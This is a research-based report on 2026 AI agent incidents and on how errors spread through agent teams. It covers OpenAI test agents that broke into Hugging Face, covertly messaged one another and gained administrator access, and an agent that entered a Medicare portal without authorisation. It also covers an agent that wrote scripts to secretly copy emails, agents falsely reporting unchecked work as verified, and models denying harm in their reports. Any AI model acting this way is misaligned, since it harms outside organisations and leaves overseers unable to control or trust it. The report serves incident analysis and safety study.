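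None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that test, and some tasks may have no known solution. The agents rarely gave up. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went to look there. They were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Setting tasks that might be impossible, with no acceptable way to abandon them, was also an operational lapse, though it is harder to spot than an open network port.

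According to Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in a week, and about 700 of them took part in the operation against Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into a public dataset.

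Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but a company that finds an intruder has to replace credentials and inspect its systems whatever the intruder wanted. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, as summarised in Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, there were about 17,600 attack actions over two and a half days, and the clean-up took Hugging Face's security team two weeks.

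OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked an internal service offline. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

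The leaders who handled the July outage did not know why the agents' messages to one another mattered, although the other team had seen some of them in May. They repaired the service and put the same kind of agent back on the same kind of task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert was clearly one that it failed to act on.

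Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert on its network prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. The following day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI went public on 21 July in a joint statement with Hugging Face.

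The first repairs came quickly after that. Within hours responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by the end of 20 July OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running at all. Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI's staff reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July, ten days after the alert. (OpenAI also paused some training and later shelved a release.)

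Part of this account has outside support. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour but, according to Fortune (2026), limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings and the containment fall outside those dates, so the evidence for them comes mostly from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent warnings that it ignored, but it may have described its clean-up too favourably.

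### A government portal and an unsent email

The agent in the Medicare case was looking for information about public spending on medicines, not taking a hacking test. On 18 June it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, it opened both public and non-public files. Australian authorities said the files contained no personal data and that the portal did not handle medical records or payments.

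The harm therefore seems to have been small, but OpenAI did not discover the access for almost eight weeks. It found it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity and told the Australian government on 10 September. The most obvious lapse is that no monitoring flagged the access as it happened. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of other organisations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. Mediafax reports that the review behind these notices will take months.

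An agent can also cause problems for outsiders without breaking into their systems. Tribune Online lists an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide, and one that submitted 19 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in August. Both used public forms, so they needed no credentials or network flaws. The burden fell on whoever had to read the submissions.

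On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a near miss from a few weeks earlier. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, explains that an internal research model in training had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the software condensed the conversation into a summary to save space. The agent then began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. When it found none, it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an address nobody had asked for, and in its reasoning it called the recipient an "attacker". It continued even after seeing the real task again. It never ran the scripts, and no email went out.

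OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If so, a safety measure produced the fault, the kind of side effect Perrow warned about. The case did no damage, but it is a useful warning because an agent with a working email account would have needed only to run what it had written.

### Noticing takes longer than acting

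| Case | Agents acted | Company noticed | Delay | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 23–24 July | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 27 July |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, with the link made on 20 July | 8 days from the first break-in | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | 10 September |

Most of the victims didn't notice either. In July Anthropic made contact with two of its three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, which is partly why that case has the shortest delay in the table. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents and rated two as critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that months passed before the company discovered or disclosed those two.

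A delay of days matters because agents work quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged nearly 300 actions an hour, based on figures in California's complaint. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At that pace, the agents could still take about 150 actions before the pause. The rule would have been too slow to help PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds, but a 30-minute limit is a great improvement on a delay of eight days.

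On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mediafax, monitoring software flagged this about 15 minutes later and a person began examining it three minutes after that, but the run continued until about two and a half hours after the contact. OpenAI also found that some similar cases had not triggered alerts of the expected severity. In others, the agent had sent requests out, but its failure to get the information requested was taken as a sign that it had not reached outside systems.

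OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in in July. That may well be true, although OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight during its investigation. But an earlier alert might not have prevented the break-in, because staff had received an alert about the same test on 27 June and let the run continue. Whoever receives an alert still has to recognise the problem and have the authority to stop a test that colleagues want to finish.

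Telling outsiders is a further step and is often slow. In September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready for publication, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer. This is understandable because the third party may need time to fix a weakness before the public hears of it. But these deadlines are for public disclosure, and the affected organisation usually needs to know much sooner so it can replace its credentials.

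### Were these only configuration errors?

Anthropic describes its July cases as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers want). It does not say that configuration was the only cause, though others could easily conclude that it was, because every incident in the July post depended on a connection that should have been closed.

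In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran tests in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Hindustan Times attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes the behaviour as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information. Tribune Online also mentions an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install.

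The 19 actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs, so the better measure is the share of runs with at least one such action, about 8%. If the runs were independent and took place under the same conditions, the data would be consistent with an underlying rate of about 4.5% to 14%. The split between the two models is weak evidence of which is riskier unless they had similar numbers of runs and similar tasks.

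Anthropic's review found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is far lower than the institute's, but the two measure different things. Anthropic looked for break-ins at real organisations in runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, many of which may never have used it. The institute counted unsanctioned actions among agents that it had put online. Neither rate can be used to predict how often an agent in ordinary office work would overstep.

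In those 10 runs, the agent had the access its operators intended and did not stay within its instructions. Giving an agent open internet access is itself a configuration choice, and a list of permitted sites might have prevented all 19 actions. But some setting could have blocked almost any harmful action, so calling these configuration errors is less useful than asking whether an agent follows its instructions when its access is what its operators intended.

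Anthropic's own cases are also evidence, though weaker, that the open connection does not explain everything, because the models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic rightly cautions that these were different exercises, so this was not a controlled comparison.

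At Hugging Face, too, agents with similar access behaved differently. Some read the messages about the attack, called it unethical in their reasoning and declined to join. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded these attempts. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges at least 80 incidents. In response, OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that every major AI developer has identified the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

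The best evidence that configuration matters also comes from OpenAI. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. Using the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold, and a company can change both without retraining the model. OpenAI designed the test and took the measurement itself, so an independent replication would be worth having before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

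## How does an error spread through a long task and between agents?

At PocketOS, the damage came within seconds of the agent's first mistake. But many agent tasks take dozens or hundreds of steps, and a mistake near the start can affect every later step. When several agents share the work, the mistake can also spread to agents that didn't make it.

### Inside one run

Wang and colleagues examined logs of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections, to find out where each mistake began. In 88 of the runs, a team of agents was trying to answer a research question, for example by browsing the web, reading files or writing code. For each run, an annotator identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, then recorded how the error spread, whether anything in the log contradicted it and what the agents did about it.

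Across the 88 research runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 50-step task, that would mean a mistake at about step 9 that didn't show in the output until about step 42. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the staff directory also made that mistake early, though its log was not among the 95.

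In 42% of the 95 runs, the first fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never performed. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key or file path, and the tool returned a success message anyway. In 11% of runs, the first fault was a misread or overlooked observation. These faults took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 when an agent made something up.

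In 68 of the runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

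Noticing a problem rarely helped. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent in charge noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and changed the next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. The loop then returned in a slightly different form.

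This also limits how much it helps to restore an agent from a saved copy of its state. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would still have had the same fault.

The percentages are best treated as rough, because a language model, Anthropic's Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet checked its work against human annotators. The research runs did come with human labels for the decisive mistake, and Claude's choice fell within one step of the label in 59% of them. Some disagreement is expected, because the labels mark the step whose correction would have saved the run, and that step can come later than the first fault.

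A bigger problem is that the sample contains only failures. If an agent notices contrary evidence and corrects itself, its run will often succeed and never enter the sample. We therefore can't use the 88% to estimate how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Claude also knew that each run had failed when it read the log, and clues are much easier to recognise with hindsight. The judgement about restoring state is also hypothetical, because nobody reran the tasks to test it.

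Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 58 runs by one of the systems, Magentic-One, a check that doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. In 26 runs (45%), the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25, most often the one that browsed the web. A developer who trusted their labels would have spent time improving the web browsing and left the real fault in place.

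### Does one mistake make the next more likely?

The simplest model of a long task assumes that each step is correct with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. The chance that all *N* steps are correct is *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is 99%, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang and colleagues treat this model only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error may change the chance of another.

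There is some evidence that an error makes later errors in the same task more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models became less accurate on later steps. They also cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose where to put the errors. SWE-agent may have failed more often on harder problems, where its next edit was also more likely to fail.

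Wang and colleagues use a small model with invented numbers to show why correction matters. At each step, a run with no error has a 3% chance of picking one up. While the error remains, each step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects errors, a 100-step run has about a 10% chance of avoiding failure. If the agent has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, that rises to about 60%. By the same arithmetic, halving the rate of new errors without adding correction would raise the chance from about 10% to only about 31%.

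### How agents pass errors to one another

Testing each agent separately doesn't show how a team of them will behave. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe. Several mechanisms can make a team less reliable than its members.

The most basic way an error spreads is that one agent accepts another agent's output as valid input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose and leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. Although neither agent has misread anything, the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive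 based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

A structured form with a required field for the airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask. But a form only reveals missing information, so if the chatbot had filled in a guess, the form would have looked complete. Experiments suggest that agents are worse at noticing this kind of mistake than an explicit error. In tests with deliberately faulty tools, cited by Wang and colleagues, agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

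Later agents may fail to correct errors made early in a task. Reid and colleagues describe a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the strongest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

Agents can also pass on errors without exchanging messages, through shared documents, calendars, databases and memory. Suppose one agent enters the wrong start date for a new employee. A second agent opens the employee's accounts on that date, and a third starts paying a salary. The second and third agents have both followed the record correctly. Correcting the date in the record won't close the accounts or recover the pay.

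Shared records are especially risky when they no longer show where a claim came from. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". Some agents make the same mistake in their original reports. In one set of tests that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. An agent that relies on such a report has no reason to open the skipped files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers work in a shared environment. The agents accepted one fabrication as fact, built a shared convention around it and then resisted correction.

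One way retries spread errors is by repeating an action that has already taken effect. Wang and colleagues report that leading models duplicated a write (a request to change stored data) in 56–74% of test episodes when the original was still in progress or arrived twice. In the same research, attaching a unique key to every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

The second is extra load. If a model makes a request three times, its harness tries each request three times, and the software that contacts the service tries each of those three times, the service may receive 27 copies of one request. That load could make a slow service fail, especially if many agents reach it at once. Microsoft's gateway failed through a similar loop, in which the response to a failure added to the load that had caused it.

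Finally, several agents may make the same mistake because they run on the same model. A planner, a worker and a reviewer might all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. In the logs, this can look as though the error spread between them, but each agent may have made it separately, in which case cutting the links between them would not help. Reid and colleagues also warn of conformity bias, a tendency to move towards whatever answer the other agents seem to favour, which grows stronger as more agents adopt that answer. Agreement among agents is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent reviewers would be.

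### Planting an error in six agent teams

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a single false claim would spread through teams of three or four agents, built with six widely used software frameworks. Two teams were chains, with each agent passing its work to later ones. Two were stars, with a manager directing the workers. The last two were meshes, where every agent could read every message.

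Xie and colleagues put a false claim in the instructions of the first agent in each of six teams. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted how many agents repeated the claim or relied on it, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it. In five teams, every agent had adopted the claim by the end. In the sixth, whose agents were arranged in a chain, 89% had. Some teams included an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

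In the star-shaped teams, the claim reached every agent when it began with the manager, but only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other when it began with a worker. A company that can check only some of its agents' work should therefore probably start with the agent that directs the others.

However, an agent's standing instructions are the text it is supposed to follow, so this experiment is close to a worst case. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message between agents and checked whether it reached the final result. In most settings it rarely or never did, but in one chain it did in 46.7% of runs on a set of calculation problems. The two tests used different claims and measured different outcomes, so their percentages shouldn't be compared directly. Still, they suggest that a team of agents is much more vulnerable to a mistake from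 a source it trusts than to a stray false statement.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. They intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 of a run and counted the rounds that the false claim had already affected. The count rose from 1.0 at step 2 to 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This is weak evidence, because a later intervention will almost always follow more affected rounds, and the count doesn't measure whether the correction worked. The conclusion may still be right, since agents that have built on a false claim have more work to redo.

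Wang and colleagues report a larger experiment in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents across 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The flat teams did better because the information in a damaged message could reach an agent by another route. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, having many routes also let a false claim reach every agent in a mesh within three steps. Extra links protect a team against losing true information but expose it to more false information, so the better structure depends on which problem is more common.

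### A simple model of spread

Suppose an agent at the online shop records the wrong delivery charge. Three other agents use the figure to write invoices, answer customers and forecast revenue, so each uncaught error causes *m* = 3 more. If checks catch a share *d* of these, an average of *R* = *m*(1 − *d*) get through, and each of those can cause three more in turn.

The expected number of errors, including the original, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ and so on. This sum equals 1/(1 − *R*) if *R* is below 1 and grows without limit if *R* is 1 or more.

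| Share caught, with *m* = 3 | *R* | Expected uncaught errors from one seed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | Grows without limit |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The threshold is *d* = 1 − 1/*m*, or about 67% here. Above the threshold, raising *d* helps most when *d* is close to it. Raising *d* from 70% to 80% prevents 7.5 errors per seed, while raising it from 80% to 90% prevents only about one more. At 50%, the tenth round alone would add about 58 errors.

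Chance causes wide variation around these averages. If each of the three new errors has an independent 30% chance of escaping, about a third of seeds produce no further uncaught errors. The average of 10 comes largely from a minority of much bigger cascades. Even when checks catch only 50% of errors, about 24% of seeds die out by chance. A company could test its agents a few times, see nothing spread and wrongly conclude that its checks were good enough.

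The model also assumes that every agent influences the same number of others. In a star with one manager and four workers, the manager's error can reach four agents, but a worker's can reach only the manager. One error at the manager can therefore become four after two handoffs, the same growth as doubling at each handoff, so the team must catch more than half of the errors to stay below the threshold. Someone who used the average number of outgoing links per agent, 1.6, would wrongly conclude that catching 40% was enough.

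Xie and colleagues use a more general version of this idea, in which a false claim initially spreads if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*. Here *β* is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a connected agent in one round, and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it. The term *ρ*(*A*), the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the pattern of links can multiply an error. It equals 2 for the star above and 4 for five agents that all read one another's messages. Unlike in the simple model, an agent can pass on the same claim round after round, so even a small *β* can be enough for it to spread if agents seldom drop it.

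To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword in teams of five agents and fitted the equations to its spread. The fitted value of *δ* was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the codeword. They may drop real mistakes more often, because a codeword can't be wrong and they had no reason to reject it.

Their condition also doesn't show whether an error will travel down a one-way chain. A chain contains no loops, so its spectral radius is zero and the formula predicts no growth, however readily agents believe one another. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. An error in a chain can ruin the work without multiplying if it survives each handoff until it reaches the agent that produces the final result.

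### Where real systems depart from the model

A real team has a limited number of agents, so a false claim stops spreading once they have all adopted it. But its effects outside the team can keep growing. For example, four agents that all use the same wrong delivery charge could send thousands of wrong invoices.

The catch rate is also unlikely to stay constant. If every check uses the same model or reads the same faulty record, an error that gets past the first check will probably get past the next. The errors still spreading after several rounds are the ones the checks are worst at catching, so an average rate measured on new errors would overstate the chance of catching them.

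The model applies only if catching an error also stops its influence. Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks messages between agents and can send false claims back for correction. When the filter could detect false claims but not block them, 3.1% of runs ended free of the planted claim, compared with 2.2% with no filter. Many of the planted claims were disguised as routine instructions, so these numbers may not apply to ordinary mistakes. Still, the result fits the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, in which agents often noticed a problem without removing its cause.

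Nobody seems to have measured *m* and *d* together in a working business. Wang and colleagues' sample can't be used to estimate the catch rate because it leaves out runs in which agents caught their errors and went on to succeed. They cite a test that placed agents in 2,250 desktop situations that already contained an error, and the agents recognised that something was wrong in at most 44% of them. If agents caught each other's errors at that rate, the total would grow without limit once each uncaught error seeded more than about 1.8 others. This is only a rough guide, since recognising a problem on a screen is a different task from checking another agent's work.

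### When the agents belong to different organisations

Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into those that one organisation controls, those that several organisations run under agreed rules, and those on the open internet with no common authority. Many of the risk factors they list for the first group also apply to the other two, and most would lower the catch rate in the model above. These include free-text handoffs, a shared base model, deference to the majority, failure to check the final output against the original request, and agents working faster than people can review. Another risk factor, agents' ability to delegate work to other agents or create new ones, would raise the number of further errors that each mistake can cause.

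A company that controls every agent can change the handoffs, replace a model or correct a shared record. Once an error reaches another organisation's agents, the company can only send a correction and hope they act on it. It may not be able to see those agents' logs, so it can't easily tell how far the error spread.

A company can also end up in this position without planning to. If it builds an agent to serve human customers and a customer sends their own agent, the two agents form a system that neither side fully controls. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly treat such a system as internal.

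As of mid-2026, the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose. When an outward-facing system did use several agents, often only one was active at a time, and it received the whole original request. Errors have fewer chances to spread in such a system than in the teams that Xie and colleagues built. The main exception is coding tools, where one agent commonly starts several others that work in parallel. This arrangement resembles the star-shaped teams, in which a false claim spread furthest when it started with the manager.

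## Which lapses do the damage, and how often?

Reports of AI incidents usually name a cause. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, for example, one explanation was that development and the live site shared a database. That is plausible, but a single incident can't show whether a separate database would have prevented the loss. To find out, someone has to recreate the situation with a separate development database, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent still does harm.

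Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this for 96 reported incidents, using a system they call ROGUE-AI. (They work at Texas A&M University and are not the Wang and colleagues who studied failed runs by teams of agents.)

### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

In the Replit test, the agent gets an offline copy of a software project under a code freeze, and a user reports that a search page is broken. A settings file directs the project's automated tests to the live database, where they rebuild the table of executives. An agent that runs these tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 records. The control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

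The researchers write the effect of the suspected cause as

*τ* = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

where *h* is the harm, *H* is the presence of the hazard and ¬*H* is its absence. The "do" means that the researchers set the condition themselves instead of observing it. In their version of the Medicare case, agents used a browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted part of a statistics portal in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 30 without it, so the estimate of *τ* is 93 percentage points.

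Software checks the final state of the files, database rows, sent mail and network log to determine whether harm occurred. The agent's own report doesn't count because it can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

AI agents also did most of the research. They collected 253 reports, checked them against more detailed sources and built 108 tests, and a model from a different developer reviewed each test. Before a test could run, a deliberately reckless script had to cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control.

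To check the builders, the researchers had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the originals. Harm occurred at almost the same overall rate in the two versions, in 11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33. But on whether each incident repeated, the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases, so the averages are more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

### How often current models repeated the mistake

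Five models ran each test three times in each condition.

| Model | Harm with the hazard, all 108 tests | Harm with the hazard, 48 tests with no attacker | Harm in controls, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 0% |

The study's best evidence comes from its control tasks, which were nearly the same but left out the proposed cause of harm. Agents almost never did harm in them.

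Wang, Alam and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 96 of the 108 tests (89%), but this measure is much more generous because one harmful session by any model was enough. The five main models accounted for 57 of these tests. Older or weaker models added 23, and the other 16 reproduced the harm after the researchers adjusted the test, for example by giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out. Only 32 tests showed a statistically significant difference between the incident and its control across the five main models.

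The 12 tests that never got an agent to fail include versions of the disputed Kiro outage at Amazon and the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club. Published accounts of these incidents give the destructive command but little of the conversation before it, so the researchers had to guess what led the agent to run it. Their failure to reproduce the Kiro deletion therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times' sources.

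Differences between tests explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2%. The Replit test is an exception, because its results varied widely by model. Agents deleted the live records in about half the sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 66 attempts, GPT-5.6-sol never did in three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did once in three. Gemini and DeepSeek must therefore account for most of the deletions.

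Newer models may also cause harm less often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the tests, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same tests. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic's safety filter blocked another 30 tests.

### Wrong targets and unchecked authority

Besides running tests, the researchers classified 199 incidents in which an agent's own action caused harm. Of these, 72 happened in real use. The others were mostly attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, along with developers' evaluations and threat reports. An attacker was involved in only 10 of the 72 real-world cases, compared with 88 of the 89 demonstrations, so security demonstrations alone give a very misleading picture of what goes wrong in practice.

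The most common cause in the 72 cases was a wrong target (23), where the agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount. The second most common was unchecked authority (21), where the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. Ten agents left the scope of their task, and seven broke an explicit instruction. Data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases.

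These labels describe the agent's decision better than they describe the operator's lapse. When several causes fitted, the labellers chose the one closest to the decision, and used "unchecked authority" only when nothing else applied. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would probably count as a wrong target, even though an over-broad token made it possible. So 21 is the minimum number of cases in which narrower permissions or a confirmation step might have helped. Another model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels and chose the same root cause in 55.

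The five models caused harm in 29–44% of test sessions involving unchecked authority, compared with 17–21% of those involving wrong targets.

For all five models, tests without an attacker also led to harm more often than tests of untrusted instructions, the category that covers prompt injection. The difference was large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26% against 0%) and tiny for DeepSeek (29% against 28%). But the harm rate was highest, at 49–73%, when the user had installed a malicious tool or package, so the results don't show that accidents are generally worse than attacks.

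To find the reason behind each mistake, the researchers then took 208 harmful sessions, returned to the moment just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose again five times, changing one thing in the context. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm by at least half. The most common effective changes were removing the request or pressure that had prompted the step (63 sessions) and showing the agent the hazard (53). In another 42 sessions, the agent saw the hazard and went ahead anyway, and no change helped. DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for 37 of those 42.

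An ordinary feature of cloud storage can lead an agent to destroy files. Apple's iCloud can move a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. In one test, an agent tidying such a folder copied the placeholders, then deleted the originals. Two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, took this test with approval prompts switched off, and both destroyed files in all three attempts. They did no harm in nine other deletion and publishing tests, and both asked for permission in the Replit test.

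### Warnings, rules and outside checks

For each model, the researchers chose the 7 to 11 tests in which it had most reliably done harm, then added different kinds of text. Without added text, the models did harm in 85–98% of sessions. Restating the rule in the user's message reduced that only to 67–80%, which makes it less surprising that Lemkin's repeated instructions failed. With a note that stated the hazard but not its consequence, the rate was 58–82%.

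A note giving both the hazard and its consequence, placed after each tool's output, worked better. One such note warned that the tests would drop the live database. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 sessions, though the worst of the other models still did harm in 62%. Notes of the same length about something else had almost no effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

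Anyone who knows enough about a hazard to write a warning could often remove the hazard instead. Warnings are more useful when an outside service has information the agent lacks. For instance, Railway's software could display a warning that a volume holds live data and that deleting it also deletes the backups.

The study also tested defences taken from incident reports and vendors' fixes. The table below adds up the results for all five models. The last column gives the results after the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to see whether the defence still caught it.

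| Defence | Harmful sessions | After the action changed form |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as permitted lists, narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from and where it may go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

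The rows cover different incidents, so the tests may account for some of the difference between them. Still, a check that recognises only one form of an action is weak. In the Medicare test, one check blocked the entry of a saved password on a site the user hadn't named. When the site instead offered a button that reused the saved session, GPT-5.6-luna pressed it in one of three attempts.

Confirmation looks perfect partly because the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and a busy employee may be less careful. GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than with no defence (94 of 234), while the other four models completed a larger share.

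The researchers ran a version of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents, half of which couldn't finish their task because their decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent. When a configuration file mentioned a shared message board, 11 of these 35 posted requests for help. When the same line mentioned a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted. In a separate run, the prompt forbade messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That prompt also contained a sentence about scoring that the original reports lack, which may have added pressure. Even so, removing the mention of the board was far more effective at preventing posts than forbidding them.

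### What the published counts measure

The harm rates of 18–33% don't measure how often agents fail in everyday work, because the tests were built from cases in which something had already gone wrong. Estimating an everyday rate would require the number of tasks that ended in harm and the total number of tasks. Incident catalogues include at best some of the harmful tasks and don't record the total.

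The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news coverage. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) counts breaches caused by agents and faster attacks on companies as one incident. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) records a software company's forecast rather than any actual harm. A count of such entries would measure press attention more than losses.

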